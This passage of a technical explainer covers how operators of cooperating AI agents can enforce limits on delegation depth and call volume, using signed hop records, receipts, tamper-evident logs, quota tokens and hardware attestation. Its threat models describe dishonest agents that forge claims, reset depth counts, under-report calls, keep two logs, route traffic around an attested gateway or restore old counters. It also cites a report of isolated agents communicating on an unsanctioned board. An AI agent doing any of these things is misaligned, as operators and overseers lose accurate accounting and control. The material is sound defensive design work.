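The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. These included impersonating a sender, changing the amount or the beneficiary, adding an agent to the path, and replaying an old request. It missed one attack, in a test of a single component, where the researchers added the right to approve reimbursements to the permissions that the patient's agent gave the hospital's agent. The software checked who was on the path but didn't compare permissions from one hop to the next.

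In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent was dishonest. It had the shared key because the design required it to. It raised the maximum claim from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, computed a new code and signed the request with its own key. The insurer's agent accepted the request. The code was valid, but it showed only that someone with the shared key had produced it.

A depth count would have the same weakness. If all agents in the chain protected their hop records with one shared key, the visa agent could delete the flight specialist's record and write a new one showing that the planner passed the task directly to the visa agent. If each agent had its own key, the visa agent would have to forge the planner's signature. Donno and colleagues likewise suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain or having each agent sign a statement about its own hop.

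The receiver must also check whose key signed the record. APNIC reports that one of the routers SIDN Labs tested accepted any signature from a registered key, even if the key belonged to a different network. An agent with this bug would accept a planner's record that the visa agent had signed with its own key.

In the NTNU prototype, all the protections together took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes. This overhead is small for an agent that takes seconds or minutes over a task. Hop records would add data with every hop, but a depth limit of 4 also limits the number of records.

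### Passed-on work that looks like a new task

Even with separate keys and honest checks, a peer can throw away the whole chain and start a new one. Suppose the visa agent receives a question at depth 4, the maximum. It isn't allowed to pass the question on, so it sends this message to the embassy agent instead:

```json
{
  "taskId": "t-903",
  "maxDepth": 4,
  "text": "Does a French citizen need a visa for Japan?",
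  "records": [
    { "from": "visa-agent", "to": "embassy-agent", "signature": "c41f..." }
  ]
}
```

The visa company also has its own customers. If one of them had asked the same question, the visa agent could have sent an identical message, because in both cases it chooses the task ID, writes the text and signs with its own key.

The embassy agent therefore can't make a rule that accepts the customer's question and refuses the passed-on one. Accepting this message lets the visa agent reset the depth whenever it likes, but refusing it leaves the visa company's own customers without an answer. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because a signature can prove that an agent made a statement but not that the agent left out an earlier one.

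The designs above must all trust whoever starts a chain. In SAODV, each originator chooses its own random number and maximum hop count. Laws and colleagues require a valid user to sign the first message and assume that users are honest, so a peer that controls a user's key can start any number of chains.

Signed records still make a reset less attractive, because the visa agent has to start the new chain in its own name and can't pretend the work came from somebody else. Without signatures, it could write a lower number and others could only guess which agent did it.

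### Would a limited supply of root tasks help?

One possible reply is to require a scarce grant to start a chain. An issuer that the operators trust could give each operator, say, 1,000 grants a day, and agents would refuse any new chain that lacked one. Each grant would name the operator responsible for the chain.

BGPsec works in a similar way. Receivers use it together with a register that shows which network may announce each block of addresses, so an attacker can't simply start a new path to someone else's addresses. This works because each block has a known holder. A question about visas has no such holder, because any operator might have a customer who wants to ask it.

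Grants would help against some peers. Software that resets the count by mistake would probably have no grant to attach, so its message would fail. The issuer could also withhold grants from an operator that only passes on other people's work, since that operator would not need them.

But the visa company needs grants for its own customers, and it could use the spare ones for resets. The message would again be identical for a real customer question and a reset, with a valid grant attached. Suppose the company has 600 customer questions a day and 1,000 grants. With the earlier figures of 3 new tasks per task, a limit of 4 hops and 5 cents a task, each new chain causes up to 120 tasks for other agents, or $6.00 of work. The company could use its 400 spare grants to impose up to $2,400 of work a day on other agents, or more if the agents created more than 3 tasks each.

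The issuer could reduce the supply to 600, but it would first need to know how many customer questions the company really has. It would probably have to ask the company, and would then depend on another self-reported number. Charging for grants would discourage resets if the price exceeded what an operator saves by passing work on, but honest customers would pay it too.

Another way to make root tasks scarce would be to require proof that a person started the chain. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for signed permission tokens and recommends a default limit of 5 hops. But a dishonest operator could approve its own requests, and scheduled tasks often have no person present to approve them.

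Investigations would be easier with a named operator behind each grant. For example, the flight specialist might have a record of passing on a visa question at 14:02, at depth 4, and the embassy agent might have received the same question as a new task at 14:03. One such match would be suspicious but prove little, since a customer could have asked the same question at that moment, but hundreds in a week would be hard to explain.

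Grants would therefore limit how often an operator can reset the depth, but they wouldn't show which of its new chains are resets. That limit would hold only if nobody could use a grant twice. The visa agent might give one copy to the embassy agent and another to an airline's agent, and each would see a valid grant. To detect the reuse, the two would have to compare the grants they received or ask the issuer. Quota tokens have the same problem.

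## Receipts and quota tokens: making a claimed volume checkable

Signed hop records can reveal a missing hop because each record names the next agent. A report of volume has no such links, so it can't reveal missing calls. If the flight specialist signs "I made 40 calls today", it could still have made 100, with the other 60 sent in other messages, perhaps to other operators.

An operator counts the calls it receives at its own boundary, so it needs agents' reports only when a limit covers several operators. Suppose the operators of the travel agents agree that no agent may make more than 60 calls a day to the rest of the group, so that a runaway chain can't use up one operator's budget after another. Each operator sees only the calls it receives, not the agent's total. The group can either check the agent's report against other evidence or replace reports with tokens, one of which is used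 up by each call.

### Receipts signed by both sides

A receipt is a statement, signed by both sides, that an interaction took place. Two agents could create one for each call like this:

1. The flight specialist signs its request, together with a unique call ID, the date and the visa agent's name.
2. The visa agent checks the signature and refuses the request if the signature is missing or wrong.
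3. The visa agent signs the same data and returns its signature before it starts work.
4. Both agents keep both signatures.

At the end of the day, the flight specialist reports 40 calls. An auditor then asks its partners for their receipts.

| Partner | Receipts for calls from the flight specialist |
|---|---|
| Visa agent | 35 |
| Hotel agent | 25 |
| Airline's agent | 40 |
| **Total** | **100** |

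The flight specialist signed all 100 requests, so the auditor can prove to anyone that the report is at least 60 calls too low. The partners can't exaggerate, because they would need the flight specialist's signature for every extra call. The auditor should count each call ID once, so that a retry doesn't look like a second call. The auditor should also use the date in the receipt, so that two clocks that disagree around midnight don't cause a dispute.

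Receipts establish only a minimum number of calls. If the auditor doesn't know about the airline's agent, it finds only 60 receipts. That is enough to disprove the report of 40, but the flight specialist still seems to have kept to the limit. Receipts are also better at counting calls than at measuring how much computation each one used. The visa agent could add the number of tokens its model used to the receipt, but the flight specialist would then have to sign a figure that it can't check.

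### What colluding agents can hide

If the flight specialist and the airline's agent collude, they can delete their 40 receipts or never sign any. The flight specialist then reports 60 calls, and the receipts from the visa and hotel agents match that total.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), which describes a system for detecting misbehaving computers in a network, gives a similar example. One computer borrows storage from a second and breaks the rules by asking for more before it has released the first lot. The second grants the request and doesn't report the violation. A third computer sees only a grant that looks correct, so it can't prove anything. *PeerReview* argues that a fault no honest computer can observe has little practical importance.

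That is mostly true for agents too. If the airline's agent does the 40 hidden tasks itself, only the colluders bear the load. If it passes them on to honest agents, they get receipts signed by the airline's agent, and the calls count towards its limit of 60. Two colluders can therefore make at most 120 recorded calls to honest agents, which is what the group allows any two members. But hidden calls would matter if the group also divided shared costs by volume. And if a high volume earned colluders something, they could sign receipts for calls that never happened.

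### Comparing copies of a log

With receipts alone, the auditor has to find every partner. A tamper-evident log makes the flight specialist list them itself. In PeerReview, each computer records every message it sends or receives in a log and links the entries with hashes. The hash of entry k is

h(k) = H( h(k−1), s(k), t(k), H(c(k)) )

where H is a hash function, s(k) is the entry's sequence number, t(k) its type (such as "sent" or "received") and c(k) its content. A change to an old entry therefore changes all later hashes.

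Every message includes the latest sequence number and hash from the sender's log, signed by the sender. The recipient's acknowledgement includes the same information from its own log, signed by the recipient, so each side has evidence that the other logged the message. Signing also commits each side to every earlier entry in its log, including messages to third parties.

Suppose the flight specialist wants to hide its 40 calls to the airline's agent, which is honest this time. It can't delete them, because the airline's agent holds signed hashes that cover them. It could keep two logs, one with the 60 calls to the visa and hotel agents and another with the 40 calls to the airline. Each would look complete by itself, but the partners would hold conflicting statements:

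| Holder | What the flight specialist signed |
|---|---|
| Visa agent | Entry 18 has hash 9c0e... |
| Airline's agent | Entry 18 has hash 77d2... |

This is equivocation, and the two statements together prove it, but someone has to collect both. PeerReview gives each computer a set of witnesses, and everyone who receives a signed statement from that computer forwards it to them. The witnesses pick the statements with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and ask the computer for all the entries in between. An honest computer can supply one chain that contains every hash it has signed, which a computer with two logs can't do. The witnesses also take the statements that other computers sent to this one and forward them to those computers' witnesses, in case this computer is withholding them to protect a partner.

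Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between exposed and suspected computers. A computer is exposed if there is proof against it, which never happens to an honest one. If a computer doesn't answer, the others can only suspect it, because its network connection might be slow, but they can stop dealing with it until it responds. The method needs at least one honest witness for every dishonest computer, and it detects a fault only after the fault has affected an honest computer. It would therefore catch the flight specialist's extra calls only after the partners had paid for them.

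Witnesses in PeerReview also replay the log through a copy of the computer's software and compare the results. This requires the software to always give the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. To check a volume limit, the witnesses could skip the replay and count the calls in the log. They wouldn't need to read the tasks either, since the log can contain a hash of each task instead of its text.

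### What PeerReview costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a file server, a video-streaming network and an email service:

| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an empty request to the file server | 0.08 ms | 1.62 ms |
| File server throughput, 2 witnesses per server | Full | About one third |
| Email traffic per computer, 5 witnesses each | 18.0 Kbps | 80.5 Kbps |

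Nearly all the extra time comes from signatures, and agents would hardly notice the delay. Throughput fell because each file server also replayed the logs of two others. Agents that only count entries would avoid most of that work. Each computer's email log grew by 14.4 MB an hour, or less than 125 GB a year.

Traffic is a bigger obstacle in large networks because it grows with the square of the number of witnesses. If up to 10% of the computers may be dishonest, the email service on ordinary 2007 broadband could have about 130 members before traffic became too heavy. It could grow to more than 10,000 members if its operators accepted a one-in-a-million chance that a given fault goes undetected, and the same chance that some computer has only dishonest witnesses. A few dozen operators could therefore probably run the strict version.

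In the streaming test, 100 viewers were supposed to forward video to one another, and one viewer tried to avoid its share. When it refused to forward anything, PeerReview exposed it and the others stopped sending it video. When it forwarded video only after a witness challenged it, the viewer still received most of the video in time but had to send more data than if it had cooperated. This approach should also work for agents if their partners cut off an exposed peer.

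### Records of agent conversations

Logs would be easier for operators to compare if they all used one format. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes a common format for recording what an agent did. A record can contain messages, tool calls and their results, the model's reasoning, token counts and the cost in dollars. An ID links each tool call to its result, and the operator can sign the whole record.

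The February version alone wouldn't make a volume report trustworthy. It still accepts unsigned records, to make development easier, and token counts are optional. A signed record has only one signature, so it isn't a receipt, and the format doesn't require a hash of the previous record. An operator could therefore sign 40 accurate records and leave out 60 others.

Birkholz and Heldt also want to combine the records with remote attestation and a transparency service, which keeps a log of signed statements that others can audit. If operators had to submit each record at the time of the call, they couldn't quietly drop it later. But they could still fail to submit it, so the auditor would need the partner's copy to compare with the log.

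### Tokens that a peer has to spend

With quota tokens, the group no longer needs the flight specialist's own count of its calls. An issuer gives the flight specialist 100 tokens a day, each a random serial number with the issuer's signature, and the flight specialist attaches one to every call. The receiver checks the signature, checks that nobody has used the serial number before, and then marks it as spent. A call without a token fails, so even calls the flight specialist doesn't report count toward its limit.

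As with grants for root tasks, the difficulty is copying. If the visa agent, the hotel agent and the airline's agent keep separate lists of spent tokens, 100 tokens buy 300 calls. The group can deal with this in several ways:

| Method | Who must be online during a call | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers check one shared list | The two agents and whoever keeps the list | If the list is unavailable, all calls stop |
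| The issuer ties each token to one receiver | Only the two agents | The flight specialist must decide in advance how many calls each partner will get |
| Receivers compare their lists every night | Only the two agents | The flight specialist can make 300 calls before anyone notices |

The second method suits a group with stable patterns of work. It also prevents a dishonest receiver from taking a token, refusing the call and using the token elsewhere. The first method works better if an agent can't predict whom it will call. However, whoever keeps the list has to check and mark a token in one step, just as an operator has to when checking and reserving a budget.

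All three methods depend on the issuer. It could give a friendly operator 1,000 tokens instead of 100, or give a competitor none. A group of competitors might therefore prefer an issuer that none of them owns, which could publish the number of tokens it grants each member. Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can also make as many tokens as they like.

### Privacy Pass

Simple quota tokens also reveal business relationships. If the issuer keeps the serial numbers and runs the shared list, it can see which operator called whom and when. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, prevents this with blind signatures, which let an issuer sign a number without seeing it. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) suggests using such tokens to limit AI agents, for example to 100 requests per user per hour.

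One version uses RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes an exponent e and keeps a second exponent, d, secret. All calculations use remainders after division by a large public number.

1. The client turns a random serial number into a number m and picks another random number r.
2. It sends the issuer m · r^e, which hides m.
3. The issuer signs by raising this to the power d. The result is m^d · r, because raising to the power e and then d gives back r.
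4. The client divides by r and is left with m^d, an ordinary signature on m.

The issuer knows it signed 100 numbers for this client but not which ones. When a token is used later, the issuer can't tell which client it came from, because for every possible m there is an r that would have produced the number it signed.

Someone still has to limit how many tokens each client gets. In Cloudflare's proposal, the AI platform where users log in does this, and it risks its reputation if it gives users too many. Like the user labels described earlier, the tokens would give each of a travel company's customers a separate allowance, but the hotel couldn't tell which requests came from the same customer.

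Cloudflare lists three limitations of these tokens. Issuing each one takes about half a kilobyte of communication, so issuing 1,000 takes about 500 KB. A client can't safely use one token at several websites, because the websites could link its visits. And nobody can cancel a token once the client has it, so if a website detects an attack and blocks the request, the attacker can still spend its other tokens.

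### Anonymous rate-limited credentials

Anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) were meant to solve the first two problems. The client gets one credential and can use it up to a fixed number of times, say 100, without anyone being able to link the uses. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe how the client computes a tag for each use:

tag = 1/(m + n) · T

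Here m is the client's secret, n is a counter from 0 to 99, and T is a point on an elliptic curve that both sides derive from an agreed context such as "visa agent, 5 December". The client keeps n hidden but proves that n is in the allowed range and that it computed the tag correctly. Each context has only 100 possible tags, so a 101st call has to repeat one. The server stores every tag and refuses repeats.

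In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential for 1,000 uses, about one-seventieth of the time it took to issue 1,000 single tokens of the fastest kind. Checking each use of the credential took 0.74 milliseconds, compared with 0.06 for one of those tokens.

ARC has two drawbacks for a group of separate companies. First, the limit applies to each context, so if the context names the receiver, a client with a limit of 100 can make 100 calls to every receiver. To limit the total, all receivers would have to use the same context and compare tags, as with simple tokens. Second, receivers need the issuer's private key to check a credential, and anyone with that key can create new credentials. Donno and colleagues' insurance prototype failed for a similar reason.

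The IETF's Privacy Pass working group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would keep a credential's uses unlinkable if attackers had quantum computers. Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's draft for using ARC in Privacy Pass, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), expired on 3 September.

Patton (2026) explained the problem to the group in May, in *Late binding with PQ privacy*. A quantum computer could work backwards from a tag to m + n. With a limit of 100, two tags from one client give values less than 100 apart, while the values for different clients are huge, unrelated numbers. An attacker could therefore store tags today and link them once it had a quantum computer. The blind signatures in Privacy Pass don't have this weakness, because the number the issuer sees is consistent with every possible serial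 number. A quantum computer could forge new tokens but not link old ones. Patton also described a possible repair for ARC, but its computation would grow in proportion to the limit, so it wouldn't suit high limits.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) are an alternative that keeps uses unlinkable even against quantum computers. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) proposes a way to use them in Privacy Pass. The client holds a credential with a hidden balance and proves that the balance is high enough for the call. The server then replaces it with a credential for the remaining balance. This suits agents whose tasks vary in the resources they use, because the server can deduct more for a task that uses more. The server can also cut off an attacker by not issuing a replacement. But a client has to wait for each replacement before its next call,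 so an agent making 10 calls at once needs 10 credentials. ACT also requires receivers to have the issuer's private key.

IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft built on ARC, gives up blocklists and audits of client behaviour in exchange for anonymity, because both require knowing who the client is. Companies whose agents call each other under contract usually want to know who is calling, so tokens tied to one receiver are probably enough for them. Anonymous tokens are more useful for limiting the individual people behind an agent.

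### Rate-limiting nullifiers

Rate-limiting nullifiers let a group punish an anonymous member who overspends. Each message reveals one point on a secret line that contains the sender's secret key. Finding the line, and therefore the key, takes two points.

In the formulas published by Vac, a research group, a member with the secret key a₀ does the following:

1. It computes a slope for the current period, a₁ = H(a₀, period). (The real formula also includes the application's ID.)
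2. It hashes its message to get a number x.
3. It computes y = a₀ + a₁ · x and attaches the point (x, y) to the message.
4. It attaches H(a₁), the nullifier, which is the same for all its messages in that period.
5. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a registered member computed all this correctly without revealing which member.

Suppose the key is 7, today's slope is 3, and the member sends two messages although the limit is one:

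| Message | x | y = 7 + 3x |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 13 |
| Second | 5 | 22 |

Both messages have the same nullifier, so anyone who sees them can link them. The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and the key is 13 − 3 · 2 = 7. The first message alone is not enough to find the key, because a key of 1 with a slope of 6 also gives 13. The real scheme uses numbers so large that nobody could try all possible keys. The slope changes every period, so one point from Monday and one from Tuesday lie on different lines and reveal nothing.

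Anyone who recovers a member's key can remove that member and take the deposit it paid on joining (Rate-Limiting Nullifier, *Technical side of RLN*). The limit can be higher than one message, and *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) describes the standard scheme as allowing r messages per period. One way to do this is to give each message a hidden number from 1 to r, with a separate line for each number. The member proves that the number is in range, so message r + 1 has to reuse a line, which reveals the key.

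The scheme was designed for networks where everyone sees every message, such as the messaging network Waku, but agents usually call each other privately. If the flight specialist overspends by sending one message to the visa agent and another to the hotel agent, each receiver has only one point and can't find the key. The receivers have to share their points to find it, just as they would have to share lists of spent tokens. Agents would also need to include the receiver's name and a unique call ID when they compute x. Otherwise a peer could send identical text to 100 receivers, and they would all get the same point.

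### Checking a report with something the reporter can't guess

Internet engineers had to deal with dishonest counts in TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. A TCP sender speeds up as the receiver confirms that data has arrived. Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999), in *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, showed that a receiver could make the sender transmit arbitrarily fast by sending misleading confirmations. The attacks worked on software that followed the standard.

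To check that a receiver has all the data it claims, a sender can put a random number in each piece and have the receiver return the sum, a method called a cumulative nonce. If three pieces contain 14, 82 and 37, a receiver that has all three returns 133. A receiver that has only the first two would have to guess the third number. An agent could use the same method to check that a peer received all 200 records it is charging for, though the sum wouldn't show that the peer had done any work on them.

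A later version, the ECN nonce, could also catch a receiver that reported too little. With Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), an overloaded router marks packets, and the receiver is supposed to tell the sender to slow down. A selfish receiver can hide the marks to get its data faster. The ECN nonce put a random bit in each packet, in the field that a router overwrites when it marks the packet. To hide a mark, the receiver had to guess the lost bit, with a 50% chance of being right. If each hidden mark needed a separate guess, the receiver would succeed in hiding 10 marks about once in 1,024 attempts.

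The nonce worked as specified, but few networks used it. It also took up one of the few available packet header values, which other experiments needed. The IETF therefore ended the experiment (Black, 2018, *Relaxing Restrictions on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Experimentation*). An earlier IETF draft had proposed that senders test receivers with ordinary TCP messages instead, so that receivers wouldn't need new software. Agents have plenty of room for a nonce in A2A metadata, but peers would still have to support it.

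An auditor can use the same principle to avoid collecting every receipt. Suppose the flight specialist must submit a signed list of its call IDs, and it lists only 40 of its 100 calls. The auditor then picks 10 of the partners' 100 receipts at random and looks for them in the list. The chance that all 10 are there is about 1 in 20,000. The flight specialist has to submit the list before the auditor chooses, because otherwise it could add just the calls being checked. Small omissions are harder to catch. If the specialist leaves out only 5 of the 100 calls, a sample of 10 misses all of them 58% of the time.

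## Attesting the software that does the counting

Receipts test a peer's count against evidence from the peer's partners. Remote attestation checks the program that produced the count. Suppose the flight specialist sends its calls through a gateway program that adds 1 to every depth count and stops after 60 calls a day. If the visa agent's operator could confirm that the flight specialist runs this program, it would have reason to believe the gateway's numbers.

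### From measurement to decision

Some Intel and AMD processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even someone in full control of the machine's other software should be unable to read or change. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor can also sign a report on the software it loaded there. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an internet document from January 2023, define three main roles for checking such reports:

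| Role | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The flight specialist's gateway | Produces evidence about itself |
| Verifier | A service that the visa agent's operator trusts | Judges the evidence |
| Relying party | The visa agent | Decides what to do with the result |

A check could work like this:

1. **Measurement.** When the machine starts the gateway, the hardware computes a hash of the code.
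2. **Freshness.** The verifier sends the gateway an unpredictable random number.
3. **Evidence.** The hardware signs the hash and the random number with its attestation key, which the owner should be unable to extract.
4. **Appraisal.** The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, checks the random number, and looks for the hash in a list of approved gateway versions.
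5. **Decision.** The verifier signs its result, and the visa agent applies its own rule. It might accept depth counts from approved gateways and treat the depth as unknown for everyone else.

Without the random number, the flight specialist could save Monday's evidence, replace the gateway on Tuesday and send the old evidence again. A signed timestamp would also prevent this, but many TEEs lack a trusted clock. A third method uses a service that regularly sends everyone a new identifier to include in the evidence. With any of these methods, the software could still change just after the hardware signs the evidence, so the visa agent has to decide how old a result it will accept.

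The flight specialist can show one signed result to all its partners until the result expires. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to using a passport. With 20 partners and results that last an hour, this takes 24 appraisals a day instead of 480. Alternatively, each partner can forward the evidence to its own verifier, which takes more work but suits competitors that can't agree on one verifier.

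### What attestation proves

A successful check proves that a genuine chip loaded this code, provided nobody has broken the chip's protections. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that it doesn't prove the code is correct. A gateway that fails to add 1 to its count still has a stable hash. So somebody has to review the source code and confirm that it produces the program with the approved hash. This is realistic for a gateway that only counts and forwards messages, and the language model can run outside the gateway.

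The measurement also has to cover the settings. If the gateway reads its limit from an unmeasured file, the flight specialist could raise the limit from 60 to 6,000 without changing the hash.

A correct gateway can count every call that passes through it, but to work out depth it relies on the agent to report which incoming task caused each call. If the agent receives a question at depth 4 and submits it to the gateway as a root task, the gateway records the depth as 1. Attestation therefore gives more assurance about volume counts than about depth counts.

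### The path around the gateway

Attestation also doesn't prove that all the peer's traffic passes through the attested code. The flight specialist could split its 100 calls like this:

| Route | Calls made | Calls counted |
|---|---|---|
| Through the attested gateway to the visa and hotel agents | 60 | 60 |
| From an ordinary server to the airline's agent | 40 | 0 |

The evidence is valid, and the gateway correctly reports 60 calls. The operator may not know about the other 40, because an agent can find its own way around a control. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board that July.

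A partial remedy is for the gateway to create its signing key inside the TEE and never reveal the private half. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a free field in attestation reports, which the gateway can use for a hash of its public key. The visa agent then accepts only requests signed with that key. The ordinary server doesn't have the private key, so its calls fail wherever the receiver checks signatures.

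Several gaps remain:

- A partner that colludes or doesn't check signatures will still accept the 40 calls.
- The flight specialist can run a second copy of the gateway. It has the same hash but its own key and its own count, so the two copies allow 120 calls. The group has to register one gateway key for each operator.
- Work can leave the group entirely, for example by email.

Identical copies also cause trouble for attested connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. It reports that an attacker could silently divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. This matters for a counter because each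 copy has its own total. Checking a registered key on every request should prevent a mix-up as long as the key stays secret.

### Restoring an old count

The gateway has to save its count in case the machine restarts, and the flight specialist owns the disk. The specialist could copy the saved file just after midnight, when the count is 0, make 60 calls, put the old file back and restart the gateway. Encrypting or signing the file doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine. If the specialist did this every hour, it could make 1,440 calls a day without changing the gateway's measurement.

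The gateway needs a memory that its owner can't restore to an earlier state. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory* (A2M), proposed a trusted log. A computer can add entries to it and delete the oldest ones, but it can't replace any. As in PeerReview, the entries are numbered and normally linked by hashes. A partner can send a random number and ask for the last entry, and the log signs both together, so the owner can't hide recent entries by presenting an older version of the log.

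Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, reduced the trusted part to little more than a counter and a key. Their device, called a trinket, could connect to a computer by USB. It would number the flight specialist's 18th message as follows:

1. The flight specialist gives the trinket a hash of the message and the new counter value, 18.
2. The trinket refuses if its counter is already above 18.
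3. Otherwise, it signs the hash with its own ID, the counter's ID, the old value (17) and the new value (18).
4. It sets the counter to 18.

If someone asks for 18 again, the old and new values in the signed statement are both 18. Such a statement shows only the counter's current value, and receivers don't accept it as a message number. The trinket can therefore never assign 18 to a second message, which prevents the two conflicting entries numbered 18 that the partners had to compare in the earlier example of equivocation.

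The old value also prevents the flight specialist from leaving gaps to fill later. If it jumps from 17 to 20, the signed statement covers 18, 19 and 20, and the trinket won't issue another statement for any of those numbers.

A trusted component can't be much simpler than this. To number n messages, it has to be in a different state before each one, because if a state repeated, it could assign the same number twice. That takes at least log₂(n) bits of storage, or 20 bits for a million messages.

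An attested gateway can use the trinket to detect old files. Whenever its interaction count changes, the gateway raises the trinket's counter and saves the counter's new value in the file. After a restart, it refuses any file with a lower value than the trinket's. The trinket keeps its most recent signed statements, so an honest gateway can recover if the power fails before the gateway saves one.

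A group could enforce a volume limit with trinkets alone. Suppose it registers one counter for each member, and the flight specialist's counter stands at 5,400 at midnight. Each call the specialist makes that day needs a different signed number from 5,401 to 5,460. These numbers work like quota tokens that nobody can use twice, so the receivers don't need a shared list. As with rate-limiting nullifiers, the signed hash must include the receiver's name and a call ID.

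A trinket can't establish the depth of a chain, because it counts one machine's messages and a chain passes through many machines. Measuring depth still requires a signed hop record from each agent.

### What the measurements showed

Chun and colleagues tested their log with a file service that kept copies on several servers. The usual design works only if fewer than a third of the servers are faulty. With the trusted log, the service could tolerate faults in just under half of them, with about 4% more overhead. But the log in this test was ordinary software, which a malicious owner could change. Of the five ways they considered to build the log, only a separate trusted service and tamper-resistant hardware would protect it from such an owner.

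Levin and colleagues built their trinket on a smartcard. Signing a new number took 230 milliseconds with a private key and 129 with a key that the trinkets shared. The slower method allows about 4 calls a second, which is more than enough for an agent that makes 60 a minute.

Levin and colleagues also tested a kind of under-reporting. In BitTorrent, users download a file in pieces and trade them with each other, and a user can gain by hiding some of the pieces it has. The researchers simulated trinkets that counted the pieces each user received. In a representative run with 23 downloaders, one of whom under-reported, the others stopped sending it pieces until it reported every piece it had. The under-reporter took 27% longer than the others' average to download the file, and would have taken longer still if the original source had also stopped sending it pieces.

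### Software updates

Any change to the gateway's code, even a spelling correction, changes its hash. If the flight specialist updates before the verifier has the new hash, its partners will refuse its calls. The developer should therefore publish the hash first, and the verifier should accept both versions for perhaps two weeks. If the old version lets its owner change the count, the verifier has to stop accepting it at once, even though this cuts off honest peers that haven't updated.

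An update to the gateway's code must not reset the count. If every new version started from 0, three updates in a day would let the flight specialist make 240 calls. A trinket prevents this because its counter is outside that code.

The processor's firmware, the built-in software that produces the evidence, needs updates too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains how AMD uses a hash chain to tie the attestation key to the firmware version. The chip starts from a secret seed and hashes it fewer times for newer versions. Firmware can compute the keys for older versions by hashing further, but it can't reverse the hash to get a newer version's key. A peer that restores old, vulnerable firmware should therefore not be able to pass it off as the current version.

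### Attacks on the hardware

Anyone who steals the attestation key can produce valid evidence for a gateway that isn't running, which makes the count self-reported again. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) stole Intel's key by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. This let them recognise values the chip used while signing and work out the key from them.

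In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) stopped new data from reaching memory. The processor then read the old data, which still decrypted correctly, and treated it as current. In principle, this could turn back a count in a running gateway. If the gateway changes 59 to 60 and the change never reaches memory, it may later read 59 again.

Other attacks need only software. Shen and Qin extracted the secret seed from AMD's Milan processors, which defeats the protection against old firmware. *Mior* (2026) describes how to redirect the security processor's memory traffic so that the chip never sets up some of its protections. *SKYFALL* describes how to recover protected data, possibly including a gateway's signing key, from the processor's cache.

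| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a low-cost device for DDR4 memory | Extracted secrets from TEEs |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Forged SGX and TDX evidence, stole signing keys from an SEV-SNP machine |
| Seed extraction (May 2026) | Full control of the server's software and firmware storage | Forged evidence for any firmware version on Milan |
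| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server and a small device that takes minutes to install | Forged TDX evidence, interfered with protected machines on Intel and AMD |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the software that runs the server's virtual machines | Forged SEV-SNP evidence, read and changed protected memory |
| SKYFALL (2026) | Privileged software on the server | Read data from SEV-SNP machines |

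Intel and AMD consider TEE.fail out of scope because they expect data centre operators to guard the machines. Neither planned mitigations, according to SC Media, and Intel indicated that a processor update could not change how existing chips encrypt memory. AMD published a security brief on the first stage of Shen and Qin's attack but took no action on the second, because that stage relied on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD assigned SKYFALL a vulnerability number.

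The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts, but not for a group that wants to check the flight specialist, because the flight specialist may be guarding the machine. The group could require members to rent their gateways from a large cloud provider, because a customer who rents a virtual machine normally has no physical access to the server and no control over its underlying software.

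Standard attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so Sakurai proposes that the provider sign a certificate for each chip's unique ID. The verifier compares this ID with the one in the evidence or the manufacturer's certificate, which takes about 5 extra milliseconds. A key stolen from another machine doesn't help an attacker, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's chip. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chip locations, but adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly checks, such as an in-person inspection by members. With any of these schemes, the group still has to trust the cloud provider or whoever vouches for the location.

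### Attestation for agents today

Some AI services already use attestation. Phala Network's dstack runs applications in TDX, including a chat interface for a language model. Chuang and colleagues ran that chat interface without any TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp also uses attested connections and was one of the systems affected by the diversion attack.

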